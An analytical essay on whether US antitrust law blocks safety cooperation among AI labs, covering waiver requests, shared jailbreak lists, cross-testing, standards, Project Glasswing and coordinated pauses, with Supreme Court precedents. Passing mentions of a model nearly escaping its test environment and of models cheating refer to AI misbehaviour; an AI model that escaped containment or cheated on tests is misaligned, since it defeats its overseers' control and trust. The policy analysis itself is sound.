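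Talking about the waiver turned out to be legally risky. As Stan explains, the consumers cite the request in their complaint as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead without a waiver as evidence of intent. A cautious lawyer would have preferred both men to keep quiet. Amodei's openness is therefore modest evidence that he meant what he said, though it would be stronger evidence if he had expected a lawsuit within the week.

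### Whether each company's statements fit together

OpenAI's statements in September are fairly consistent. Altman reportedly told his staff that he was unsure whether other labs would agree, told *Fortune* that egos and profit must not get in the way, and wrote on Monday that OpenAI could start work without an exemption. Lehane then said the companies didn't need an exemption to coordinate on safety. Amodei's essay had given OpenAI's leaders an opportunity to use antitrust law as an excuse, but they didn't take it.

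Anthropic's statements are harder to reconcile. The company asked for guidance in 2023, left antitrust out of its June 2026 list of obstacles to a pause, and asked for a waiver that September. One explanation is that the plan had changed. The June essay was about a worldwide pause, which would have required much more than an American waiver. The second step of Amodei's September plan was an agreement among a few companies in democratic countries, most of them American, and Section 1 applies directly to such an agreement. Anthropic may also have taken more legal advice over the summer as an agreement came closer.

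If the talks Lehane disclosed had been going on for several weeks by September 15, they began before Amodei published his request for permission to hold safety conversations, so antitrust law had not stopped every conversation. Lawyers could have kept the early talks to legally safe subjects, such as test methods, and ruled out discussing when each lab would release its next model. Amodei would then have been asking for permission to discuss the excluded subjects. Or the companies may already have been discussing what they wanted to, in which case the waiver would have reassured them without changing their behavior much. An agenda or lawyers' instructions for the meetings would help show which explanation is right.

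Anthropic has also been inconsistent about how far it would go. In June it said it expected to slow or pause if others verifiably did so. In November Amodei wrote that he continued to think "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable", though Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The June offer was conditional, so he has not strictly broken a promise. But Amodei, who asked for an exemption, wants slower progress rather than a pause, which matters to anyone who supports the exemption because it would make a pause possible.

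### Why two rivals described the same law differently

OpenAI and Anthropic are subject to the same statute and were in talks with each other, yet one asked for a waiver and the other said it was unnecessary. The simplest explanation is that they had different activities in mind. When Altman said OpenAI could begin, his main example was a safety case written before a large training run, which a company can do on its own. Lehane spoke of "safety matters", which would naturally include shared research and testing. Amodei was concerned with limits on the rate of progress. Felstead's analysis of the June offer supports this reading, because he found that the legal risk depends on what the companies commit to. If this reading is right, the two companies don't disagree about the law. Antitrust would be a serious obstacle to a joint limit on capabilities but not to most of the work OpenAI described.

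The problem with this reading is that the reported waiver was for conversations about safety, which sounds very much like what Lehane said needed no waiver. But the similar wording may describe different kinds of conversations. Discussing how to test a model carries much less legal risk than discussing when to hold one back, because a court could treat a discussion about holding models back as evidence of an agreement to restrict output.

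The companies may also have had the same activities in mind and received different advice. No court has yet decided a case about a safety agreement between AI labs, and two competent lawyers could easily disagree about how one would rule. Even if they agreed on the odds, their clients might differ in how much risk they would accept. If so, OpenAI's confidence doesn't prove that Anthropic's worry is false.

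OpenAI also had a reason to sound confident whatever its lawyers thought privately. If a company already meeting its rivals said the meetings needed an exemption, it would be admitting that they may be illegal. Lehane would probably have made the same statement whether or not OpenAI had legal doubts, so it is only weak evidence that the company had none. Amodei's statement was less convenient for his own company, which was in the same talks, so it deserves somewhat more weight as a sign of real concern.

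This disagreement gives legislators a reason to reject any general claim that antitrust law stops AI companies from cooperating on safety. OpenAI, one of the leading developers, has denied it, at least for the work then under way. But OpenAI might still refuse to sign a pacing agreement without legal protection. Congress could find out by asking each company whether it would need an exemption before promising its rivals not to train a model beyond a stated level of capability until outside evaluators approve. Altman and Lehane have not answered that question in public. If their answer is yes, they agree with Amodei about the most important part of his plan.

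## Safety cooperation that carries little legal risk

Rival labs can do a lot of safety work together without agreeing on what to sell, when to release it or what to charge. If two companies exchange a list of phrases that trick chatbots into giving dangerous advice, each fixes its own chatbot and they keep competing. Under the rule of reason, a plaintiff must first show that the exchange harmed competition, which would be hard to do.

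Those who think the antitrust barrier is overstated mainly argue that labs can already cooperate on safety with little legal risk. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) argued two years before the current dispute that developers can work together on safety if they don't share prices or business plans. Miller counts four existing paths for collective safety work, with "different degrees of protection and oversight". Hanley and Rao call the exemption request a ruse and advise on how to structure safety talks "until real leadership arrives in Washington", which suggests they don't think the talks have to wait for Congress. If labs can hold well-structured talks today, a company that says it needs an exemption first is either mistaken or wants the exemption for something else.

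How convincing this is depends on the activity.

### Publishing and joint research

Publishing a safety technique is a unilateral step, so it falls outside Section 1. It also doesn't require rivals to share secrets with one another. According to the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), the Justice Department's proposed settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, would let the software use a landlord's own data and public information, but not competitors' private data. A published safety paper is public information, and a start-up can read it on the same day as Google.

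Joint research involves an agreement, but the National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge it under the rule of reason. The act covers joint experiments, testing and exchanges of research information. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) says the act would probably cover labs that exchange technical benchmarks or work together on methods for red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave.

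Alden Abbott, the FTC's former general counsel, wants the agencies to go further and say that they ordinarily won't challenge such projects if the work stops before the commercial stage and the partners stay free to compete afterwards (Abbott 2026, *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*). He reasons that companies do too little research on their own because it benefits many people who didn't pay for it.

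Labs could still face antitrust problems over how they divide the work. If one lab studies how to read a model's internal workings while another studies how to monitor its behavior, they save money by not duplicating research. But if they also agree that one will sell to businesses and the other to consumers, they have divided a market, which is illegal per se. Felstead warns that even informal specialization can look suspicious if it reduces competition between the labs.

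A joint promise to withhold research also carries more legal risk than a joint promise to publish it. Some proposals would have developers withhold work related to a dangerous capability. There may be excellent reasons for that, but the labs would be agreeing to a restriction, and outsiders could no longer check what it covered.

### Testing each other's models

Suppose Anthropic runs its safety tests on a model that OpenAI already sells and sends OpenAI the results. OpenAI decides what to fix, and its customers get a better product. Anthropic's tests may also catch problems that OpenAI's own tests miss. Felstead thinks that this kind of cross-testing is unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns and that a court would probably uphold it.

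Testing a rival's unreleased model carries more legal risk because the tester would learn how capable the rival's next product is and, from how finished it seems, roughly when it will go on sale. The tester could then change its own prices or launch date. Felstead suggests that fear of scrutiny may be why OpenAI and Anthropic limited their 2025 exercise to public models. But ordinary commercial secrecy would explain the limit just as well, since few companies like to show a competitor an unreleased product.

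The labs can avoid much of this problem by hiring an outside evaluator to test both labs' unreleased models by the same method and report each result only to the model's owner. If the labs' own staff have to do the testing, the labs can bar those employees from product planning, an arrangement lawyers call a firewall.

The bigger danger comes from agreeing on what to do about the results. Labs have only exchanged information about quality if each decides for itself whether to release a model that failed, but if they promise each other not to release such a model, they have agreed to limit output, which carries far more risk. Felstead also gives the example of two labs that agree not to sell their safest models below a certain price so that they can afford to keep testing them. That is price-fixing, and a court wouldn't consider the safety justification.

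### Sharing information about threats and incidents

The government has already dealt with a similar problem in cybersecurity. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC noted that some companies hesitated to tell competitors about cyberattacks because their advisers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies said in a joint policy statement, which Brookings quotes, that sharing such information was "highly unlikely to lead to a reduction in competition" because it is usually very technical and quite different from prices, output or business plans. They withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration in December 2024 but said that this did not affect the 2014 statement.

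The statement doesn't fully fit AI. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group, points out that the statement focuses on items such as IP addresses and the signatures of known threats. It doesn't adequately cover jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) or deliberately corrupted training data. Its reasoning still seems to apply, because a competitor can't learn next year's prices from a jailbreak. But the agencies haven't confirmed this, and their statement wouldn't bind a private plaintiff anyway.

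Labs already share some of this information, so antitrust law evidently hasn't stopped this kind of sharing altogether. Under a 2025 agreement, members of the Frontier Model Forum can tell one another about flaws in models, threats to them and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged all three kinds of information through a system that includes antitrust safeguards.

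Labs have to be more careful with news about capabilities and accidents, since a warning that an unreleased model nearly escaped its test environment also reveals that the model exists and what it can do. Companies that exchange business data often reduce the legal risk by making the data less revealing. *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, recommends safe harbors for data that companies have pooled, anonymized or held back until it is out of date. This would work well for yearly statistics on how often models cheat, but a warning about a jailbreak is useless if it arrives six months late or doesn't describe the jailbreak. For urgent warnings, labs would do better to describe the flaw exactly and leave out the launch date, the customers and anything else the recipient doesn't need. A neutral body could check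 each message before passing it on.

The Frontier Model Forum (2026) complains that people often confuse information sharing with incident response, and the difference matters in antitrust law. Suppose OpenAI tells Anthropic that certain accounts are copying its model through distillation. Anthropic checks its own records and decides on its own to close the accounts it finds suspicious. If the two companies agree that both will cut off any customer either one reports, they are deciding together whom to serve. A customer they cut off by mistake could sue, alleging a group boycott.

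Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified that antitrust law had led members to take "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. Because of the same concerns, they had not discussed how to counter it at all. Their caution about joint countermeasures is understandable, but they seem too cautious about identification, since the useful information includes account details and network origins, which closely resemble what the 2014 statement covers.

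Meserole's testimony is some of the best evidence that fear of antitrust law stops useful work. Distillation costs the labs money, so they have a commercial reason to fight it together, which makes it hard to argue that they used the law as an excuse. Meserole is not neutral, because his organization's members would benefit from legal protection. But he named a particular conversation that didn't take place, which is more informative than a general complaint about legal uncertainty.

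### Writing common standards

As Abbott points out, almost every technical standard limits somebody's design choices, so that alone doesn't make a standard illegal. A court would ask whether the requirements had a sound technical basis, whether competitors could take part in writing them, and whether companies were free to ignore them. Congress has also extended rule-of-reason treatment to organizations that develop standards.

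AI developers could lower the legal risk further by standardizing how to measure a danger and leaving each company to decide how to respond. For example, they could publish a common test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons. Start-ups could run the same test, and customers could compare the scores. If the developers also adopt minimum safeguards, they should leave every company free to exceed them, so that companies can still compete on safety.

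In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court considered a fire-safety association's vote on whether to allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, in its model electrical code. Makers of steel conduit recruited new members to attend the annual meeting and vote against the proposal, which failed. The Court held that their campaign was not immune from antitrust law. Open membership made the abuse easier because anyone could join and vote. A body that writes AI standards would therefore also need voting rules that stop a few companies from controlling the result.

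The venture capital firm a16z (2026) asked the agencies for safe harbors for cooperation on AI evaluation, open standards and information about misuse. It also wanted the agencies to keep treating exchanges of future prices, output and "innovation plans" as highly suspect. Since a16z profits when start-ups do well, its support suggests that start-ups could benefit from common standards if the large labs can't use the standards to keep others out.

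### Why Project Glasswing drew an antitrust complaint

In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave more than 40 companies early access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and repair security flaws in important software. Anthropic did not release the model to the public because it feared that attackers would use it. Madhavi Singh argued in ProMarket that the program risked violating Section 1, even though it might seem an obvious example of harmless cooperation.

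Singh objects to the closed membership. The members, which include Apple, Google and Microsoft, share technical information and best practices with one another. Google can use Mythos to secure its browser before rival browser makers can, and the security company CrowdStrike has access that smaller security firms lack. Singh also finds it unclear how anyone decided which companies operate critical infrastructure, since OpenAI, Meta and Oracle were missing. She thinks a court might see the arrangement as a joint refusal to deal with outsiders, which can be illegal per se.

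This part of Singh's argument depends on who chose the members. A company can normally decide which customers get a new product first, so if Anthropic drew up the list alone, the exclusions look unilateral. The complaint would be much stronger if Google and the other partners helped decide to keep competitors out. Singh refers to a collective decision to exclude outsiders but offers no evidence that the partners made one. Her concern about information exchange doesn't depend on who chose the members, because they share information with one another either way.

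Open membership, the usual way to reduce antitrust risk, doesn't always suit safety work. If Anthropic had let anyone join Glasswing, it would have given the model to the attackers it was worried about. A better approach would be to publish the security conditions for joining and admit any company that meets them. The Frontier Model Forum has a milder version of the same problem. It restricted its 2025 information-sharing agreement to members but now plans a trial with other frontier developers.

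In her article, Singh raised the possibility of an illegal cartel within weeks of the program's launch, so the legal risk is hard to dismiss as imaginary, but it did not stop Anthropic and its partners from going ahead. Singh wanted the Justice Department to review the project and set limits, and noted that it had reviewed joint projects quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Competitive Enterprise Institute cited her warning for a different purpose, to request a safe harbor.

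### What the Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts

The best-known survey of expert opinion is the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on November 17. The Chamber, a business lobby, asked its contributors about rival developers that decide together, for safety's sake, to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Is such a deal ordinary cooperation that helps competition, or does it need special protection? The Chamber offered two answers:

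1. No exemption is needed, because existing principles can already tell genuine, narrowly tailored safety cooperation from a plain restraint on competition.
2. An exemption or guidance is needed, because such agreements carry obvious antitrust risk whatever the motive.

Most often, contributors preferred guidance without an exemption. Several rejected any special treatment, and at least one was willing to consider an exemption. One contributor chose the second answer but wanted only guidance, partly because agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

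An expert who opposes an exemption may think that the law already permits the agreement it would cover, or that the law forbids the agreement and should continue to. Opposition to an exemption in the survey therefore doesn't by itself show that the legal barrier is overstated, although the survey is often taken as support for that view. One contributor who opposed an exemption argued that the major developers have shown that their incentives don't lead them to protect the public, and wanted the government to regulate AI in advance. That argument is about whether to trust the companies, not whether their lawyers are too cautious.

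The question also covered slowing the release of new capabilities, which is much riskier than anything else in this section. Experts who would let ordinary antitrust law deal with a slowdown would presumably let it deal with a shared jailbreak list too, but the Chamber didn't ask them. The second answer combined an exemption with guidance, so neither answer quite matched the view of anyone who wanted only guidance. Some contributors said that neither answer fit or that both were true.

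The sample also has limits. The Chamber chose the contributors itself, so they aren't a random sample of antitrust lawyers, although it describes them as leading experts from across the political spectrum. It quotes them anonymously, so readers can't tell whether any of them advise AI companies or their competitors. It also reports the results with words such as "several" and "most" instead of giving counts. The survey is good evidence that some respected specialists see no need for an exemption, but it doesn't show what share of the profession agrees.

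### Whether uncertainty is enough to stop lawful work

Felstead answered much of this argument in March 2026, six months before Amodei asked for a waiver. He argued that uncertainty deters even lawful projects, partly because a company under commercial pressure may decide that the legal, financial and reputational harm from an investigation outweighs the benefits of working together.

His argument is easier to see with some invented numbers. Suppose a joint test is worth $1 million to a lab, and the lab's lawyers see a 0.5 percent chance that it leads to a $1 billion loss. The expected loss is

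$$0.005 \times \$1{,}000{,}000{,}000 = \$5{,}000{,}000$$

A company that cared only about money would turn the test down, even if its lawyers were 99.5 percent sure that nothing would go wrong. The test might be worth far more than $5 million to the public, but the company wouldn't receive that benefit.

Critics can use the same arithmetic. If the labs use an outside evaluator and never discuss launch dates, the chance of a ruinous loss might fall to one in 10,000. The expected loss would then be $100,000, and the test would be well worth doing. So the two sides disagree mainly about how much risk a sensibly designed project still carries. No court has ruled on such a project, so nobody knows the real figure.

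History partly supports Felstead. The Supreme Court warned in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) that businessmen who are unsure what the law forbids may avoid conduct that would help competition. The Court was discussing criminal penalties, so its warning applies with less force to civil cases. The hesitation over cybersecurity that the agencies found in 2014 is a closer parallel, because companies were avoiding conduct the agencies considered harmless.

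The evidence about AI labs is thinner. According to Just Security, employees of leading developers often say in off-the-record meetings that their companies' lawyers prevent more cooperation. Readers can't check these anonymous remarks, and the people who wrote the article helped develop legislation on the subject. The article argues that existing legal routes are too slow, since an official opinion often takes months and researchers may need to warn a competitor within days. The research act is also a poor fit for quick, informal contact, because its rule-of-reason protection applies to people who make or carry out a contract.

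This is a good objection for emergencies, but labs could prepare for much of their routine work by signing one agreement that lists what their engineers may tell each other, with the categories approved by lawyers in advance. The Frontier Model Forum's members did something similar in 2025. Under such an agreement, an engineer who finds a new jailbreak would only need to check that jailbreaks are on the list before sharing it.

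Just Security also argues that the withdrawal of the general guidelines in 2024 made the uncertainty worse. Lawyers lost a useful explanation of how the agencies would analyze a joint project, but the guidelines' safe harbors probably wouldn't have protected the largest labs. The general safe harbor applied only to collaborators with a combined market share of no more than 20 percent. The safe harbor for research required at least three other independent efforts that could serve as close substitutes.

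### Where the two sides agree

Felstead and the critics agree on more than the word "ruse" suggests. Felstead writes that his argument does not imply that frontier labs should be exempt from antitrust scrutiny. Neither side defends exchanging prices or sales plans in the name of safety. Felstead and many of the Chamber's contributors also think that official guidance would help, which suggests that the law is not yet perfectly clear.

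Felstead and the Chamber's contributors disagree more about legislation. Felstead wants Congress to protect some safety cooperation by statute, while most of the contributors would leave the matter to the agencies. But the companies reportedly sought an exemption for a slowdown, which Felstead agrees is legally dangerous. Whether companies can lawfully share jailbreaks doesn't settle whether that request was justified.

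The companies could resolve some of the uncertainty by describing a particular project to the authorities. In September 2026, a senior American official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

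## Agreements to slow down or pause, where the legal risk is greatest

Labs can share jailbreaks and still compete to build the best model, but if they agree to slow down, they promise one another to compete less, at least for a while. Felstead writes that a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure open to the industry, and it is also the kind of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

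### Why a pause resembles a limit on output

An "output restriction" is an agreement among competitors to limit what they produce, develop or make available. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court explained that judges ordinarily treat price-fixing and limits on output as illegal per se because "the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high". A pause looks much the same in form, because competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products.

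A limit on capability fits the term less exactly, since the labs could still sell as much access to their existing models as customers wanted. But customers might have to wait longer for a better product than they would under competition, as they might if two bakeries kept baking as many loaves as before but agreed not to sell sliced bread until next year. The consumers who sued in September make this kind of complaint, arguing that a slowdown would reduce the value of their paid subscriptions, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

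The government has previously challenged agreements to slow research. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to hold back the development of pollution controls. The companies settled, so no court decided which test applied, but the suit suggests that an agreement can lead to a government lawsuit even if it doesn't affect current sales.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act exempts joint research from the per se rule, but it probably wouldn't protect a pause. It excludes agreements that restrict how a participant markets, distributes or provides its products, and Felstead concludes that this exclusion may cover development pauses.

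### A pause triggered by a failed test

The most developed proposal is *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Their scheme, as Felstead summarizes it, has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and withholds related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure. They too stop developing and deploying similar models and withhold related research.
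4. During the pause, researchers analyze the dangerous capability and developers put safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume work only after they reach certain safety thresholds.

Suppose OpenAI's newest model turns out to be good at helping people make biological weapons. In the second step, OpenAI stops work on it, which it could do today without consulting anyone. In the third step, Google stops work on a similar model, even if that model hasn't failed a test. Most of the antitrust risk comes from this step, because one company's bad result keeps another company's product off the market.

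Much also depends on who decides which models are "similar". A lab that has just failed a test would benefit from a broad definition, which would stop rivals from overtaking it during the pause.

Alaga and Schuett describe several versions of the scheme, and the antitrust risk rises with the strength of the commitment. In the weakest version, the labs promise nothing and pause only because of public pressure. Felstead sees little antitrust concern here, since a lab that decides for itself has not agreed to anything and its rivals remain free to continue.

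In a stronger version, each lab signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor, who tests all of its frontier models. The lab promises to pause if its own model fails or if the auditor reports that another developer's model has. Felstead considers this more defensible than a direct pact, but he warns that the promises would still work like a coordinated restraint. If the auditor were independent and used objective tests that left no room for discretion, he thinks the labs could at least plausibly argue for the rule of reason. He also raises, without settling, the possibility that the auditor could qualify as a standards organization, which would secure rule-of-reason treatment by statute.

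Separate contracts may protect the labs less than they appear to. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of two affiliated theater chains sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and asked them to restrict how cheaply other theaters could show their films. The Supreme Court allowed the inference that the distributors had agreed with one another, partly because each knew that the others had received the proposal and that it would work only if nearly all of them accepted it. Labs that shared an auditor would be in a similar position, because each contract would refer to failures by the other labs' models.

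In the most binding version, the labs contract directly with one another. They commission a third party to run the tests, tell one another about failures, and pause until they reach the agreed thresholds. Felstead sees a "considerable risk" that a court would treat this as an output restriction and hold it per se illegal.

Alaga and Schuett also consider a pause that the government requires by law. Labs that obeyed would not violate antitrust law, even if the pause covered the same models for the same length of time as a private agreement would. Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

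His estimates are a lawyer's judgment, because no court has ruled on a pause of this kind. In a March 2026 Lawfare article, he listed coordinated pausing among the "hard antitrust cases" rather than calling it plainly illegal.

### The engineers who refused to compete on price

A lab that defended a pause on safety grounds would have to address *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The Society had 69,000 members, about 12,000 of them consulting engineers who worked on structures such as bridges and office buildings. In 1964 it adopted a rule against competitive bidding, under which a customer had to choose an engineer by background and reputation before discussing the fee. If the customer insisted on comparing prices first, the engineer had to withdraw.

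The government sued in 1972. The Society admitted the essential facts and defended the rule as a safety measure. It argued that designing a sound and economical structure takes a lot of testing and calculation, and that engineers who had to offer the lowest price would do less of it and endanger the public. People who worry about an AI race make a similar argument about labs that rush to release models before testing them properly.

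The parties compiled a large trial record, but the trial court made no finding on whether price competition had actually led to dangerous buildings. The U.S. Supreme Court held that no such finding was needed. If a court took the same approach to AI labs, it might never weigh their evidence that racing is dangerous, even if their defense depended on it.

The Court explained that the rule of reason, despite its name, does not allow every reasonable argument for a restraint. Judges ask whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, and the Society was arguing that competition itself was harmful. Its defense also helped prove the government's case, because the ban could protect safety in the way the Society described only by keeping prices up. A safety defense of a slowdown pact would have the same problem, because the pact could serve its purpose only by delaying better models.

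The Court also said that competition tends to improve safety as well as price, because customers care about both. It accepted that there might be exceptions, but it would not let judges consider whether a particular case was one. Cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all cause serious harm, so the Court said that exempting potentially dangerous goods from the law would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

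After the decision, the engineers could still ask Congress for an exemption, and the government accepted that the court order didn't stop them from lobbying. Each engineer could also refuse to discuss a price until he understood the project. AI labs likewise have considerable freedom to lobby together for a law limiting how fast they develop AI, and each can slow down on its own.

The labs could try to argue that their case is different. The engineers' ban concerned price and applied to simple and complicated projects alike, whereas a pause could be limited to models that failed a particular test. Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Rehnquist, thought the ban was far too broad even if better engineering counted as a benefit. He wanted to leave open whether courts could ever consider benefits other than increased competition when judging a profession's rules.

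But Blackmun wrote for only two justices, and his reservation concerned professions with a long history of regulating themselves. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), a unanimous Court still relied on the majority opinion in the engineers' case when it refused to give special treatment to restraints that supposedly served important social goals.

### Escaping the per se rule

Some lawyers would answer that courts now apply the per se rule more narrowly, as in *NCAA v. Board of Regents*. Two universities challenged restrictions on televising college football, and Justice Stevens, who had also written the engineers' opinion, wrote for the Court. The restrictions limited output, but the Court still applied the rule of reason because college teams can't produce a football game unless they agree on rules such as the size of the field and the number of players.

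AI labs would find it hard to say the same, because they regularly release models without any agreement among themselves. They might do better with another point Felstead mentions, that courts may hesitate to apply the per se rule to a type of arrangement they have little experience with. An evaluation-triggered pause would be new to courts, but a judge might still see it as an ordinary output restriction with a new purpose.

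*Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* suggests that a professional body for AI developers, comparable to the American Medical Association, could instead forbid its members to build unsafe AI. The paper argues that a court might plausibly review such a ban under the rule of reason if it did not directly affect price or output and corrected a market failure, such as customers' inability to judge what the professionals know. The output condition looks hard to meet, because a ban that stops engineers from building a model also stops their employer from selling it. The paper does not claim that the ban would survive in court.

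Avoiding the per se rule would help the labs but wouldn't guarantee that they would win. The football restrictions were illegal even under the rule of reason, and the labs would still need to identify a benefit to competition.

### Safety as a feature of the product

One possible benefit is a better product. In the engineers' case, the U.S. Supreme Court listed safety among the things customers bargain for, along with quality, service and durability. If outside tests showed that models released after a pause were more reliable, the labs could cite those results to argue that the pause improved quality. The engineers' ban, by contrast, applied whether or not a particular low bid led to bad work.

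The Court also mentioned in a footnote that judges had upheld some marketing restrictions related to product safety, but those restrictions had no anticompetitive effect and served a seller's main purpose of protecting the public or avoiding liability. It would be hard to show that a pact keeping several rivals' new models off the market had no anticompetitive effect.

A bigger difficulty is that a pause agreement makes the choice between safety and speed for every customer, including those who would accept more risk to get a more capable model sooner. Without an agreement, customers who want a safer model can still buy one from a lab that takes longer over testing. The engineers ran into the same problem when they pointed out that Congress had told federal agencies to choose engineers in much the way the Society recommended. The Court replied that one buyer's reasonable decision not to shop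 for a lower price didn't entitle sellers to impose that decision on all other buyers.

The labs could answer that customers can't tell which models are safe. Many probably can't, because they have no way to check whether a model would help someone build a weapon. But the labs could inform them without agreeing to pause, by publishing test results or having an outside body certify their models. A plaintiff could point to these as less restrictive ways to achieve the same benefit. The argument from quality therefore supports common tests better than it supports a common pause.

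### Harm to people outside the market

The argument from quality also leaves out most of the people a pause is supposed to protect. Felstead thinks there may be merit in the argument that frontier AI is "different in kind", because the possible harms are catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not parties to any transaction. He suggests that a court might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause that depended on test results.

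This argument exposes a gap in the engineers' opinion, where the Court assumed that competition would favor safety because buyers value it. A company that buys an AI model to write software has little reason to pay extra to keep strangers from using the same model to design a pathogen. Suppliers competing for its business will offer it better software, and the risk of a pathogen may hardly affect the sale.

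Still, a falling bridge can kill people who never hired an engineer, and the Court knew that dangerous products can harm the general public, but it left the problem to Congress. Judges would also find it very hard to decide how many months of lost progress a given reduction in the chance of a disaster is worth, when specialists disagree about that chance. A contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce collection feared that if courts accepted one benefit unrelated to competition, they would go on to accept many others.

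Existing law might deal with dangerous AI products after they cause harm, as the former FTC chair Lina Khan reportedly believes. The antitrust scholar Hovenkamp (2026), in *Antitrust and AI’s Threat to Humanity*, doubts that this is enough. He argues that many organizations set safety standards in advance for things like building materials, which would be hard to explain if enforcement after the fact worked so well. His point is especially persuasive for harms that nobody could repair or compensate. His argument supports preventing harm in advance, but a regulator could do that without an agreement among rivals to slow down.

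### Slowing down because a rival did

The labs may be able to slow down or pause without an agreement. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco* (1993), the Supreme Court described how a few large firms can keep prices high by watching one another, and said that this was "not in itself unlawful". The same reasoning seems to apply to labs that pause in response to one another. Even the consumers suing the labs accept part of this. Huamani reports that they don't object to companies that individually decide to slow down for safety.

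The wording of an announcement matters, though. If a lab says it won't release a model until the model passes the lab's own tests, it is describing its own decision. If it says it will pause as long as its rivals do, it comes closer to making an offer, and a rival that replies "so will we" may appear to accept. According to Stan, the consumers' complaint presents the September statements this way, with Amodei's essay as the offer and the response to it as the acceptance. That interpretation would be much more convincing if the executives had named a date or a capability limit.

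Courts may also infer an agreement from conduct that makes little business sense unless rivals join in. A lab has less selfish reason to stop work on its best model while others could catch up than a gas station has to match a competitor's higher price. The complaint cites a July statement in which lab employees described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The employees were asking for government help, but plaintiffs could use their words to argue that a lab would slow down only if it expected the others to do the same.

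The labs could reasonably reply that a company might delay a model because it fears an accident, a wave of lawsuits or the resignation of its safety researchers, whatever its rivals do. The plaintiffs may have trouble dismissing these motives because, as Stan notes, their complaint doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

So a lab can lawfully slow down after a rival does, if it decides independently. But the rival has to slow down first without knowing whether anyone will follow.

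### Why the terms that make a pause work also prove an agreement

Felstead describes a dilemma. A pause needs commitments, a duty to notify the other labs, some means of verification, and consequences for anyone who defects. Those same features show that the labs have an agreement and what its terms are.

If Anthropic were willing to stop training a model only if Google stopped too, it would want more than a vague expression of goodwill. It would want a promise from Google, inspectors to confirm that Google had stopped, and a penalty in case Google secretly started again. Each of these would make the pause more likely to last. But the promise, the inspectors' reports and the penalty clause would also give a plaintiff's lawyer who obtained them most of the evidence needed to prove that the companies had agreed.

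Price-fixing cartels need similar arrangements. A member can profit by secretly undercutting the others, so successful cartels often monitor their members' sales and punish those that cheat. A pause agreement with monitoring and penalties may therefore look like a cartel to an antitrust enforcer.

The labs could reduce the legal risk by removing the binding terms, but they would then have little more than a public appeal. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead says this was because none could be confident the others would follow. That may be part of the reason, but some labs probably didn't want to pause in the first place.

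The dilemma is hardest on labs that want the assurance of a pact while claiming that each acted alone. It is less serious for labs that sign a pact in public, because nobody would need the inspectors' reports to prove that it existed. The argument would then be about whether the pact was reasonable. Precise triggers, an independent auditor and a fixed end date would probably help the defense, if a court was willing to hear one.

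Felstead concludes that even if the labs solved the verification problem, Anthropic's lawyers "may have good reason to advise against" a coordinated pause under current law. A lawyer could give that advice even if they expected the company to win, since years of litigation could be costly.

### How far the skeptics agree

Many of the lawyers who think antitrust fears are exaggerated are writing mainly about cooperation other than slowing down or pausing. Miller writes about "collective safety work", and Hanley and Rao about safety talks. Someone could agree with them and still expect a court to strike down an agreement not to build a more capable model. Brundage and colleagues, who defended collaboration between labs in 2020, noted that antitrust law generally treats direct limits on output as illegal per se.

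One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce collection argued for "no exemption" but agreed that deals to slow innovation carry "obvious antitrust risk regardless of motive". The same contributor thought the labs might well need a business review letter. Another thought any explicit coordination would need an exemption or guidance.

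## What a private antitrust suit could cost an AI company

A lab that joins an agreement to slow down probably has more to fear from lawsuits by its customers than from prosecutors, even though Section 1 carries criminal penalties. Several rules make losing such a lawsuit far more expensive than losing an ordinary commercial dispute.

### Why companies fear these suits

Under Section 4 of the Clayton Act, anyone whose business or property suffers from an antitrust violation can recover three times the loss, plus "a reasonable attorney's fee". The defendant pays its own lawyers even if it wins, and also pays the plaintiff's if it loses.

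Even after trebling, most customers' losses are too small to sue over. If two bakeries fix the price of bread and a family overpays by $50 in a year, the family could recover $150, which wouldn't pay for an hour of many lawyers' time. A class action lets a few customers sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. A judge first has to certify the class, which means deciding, among other things, that the questions its members share matter more than their differences. Companies often settle soon after certification, because they could then owe damages to millions of customers instead of a handful.

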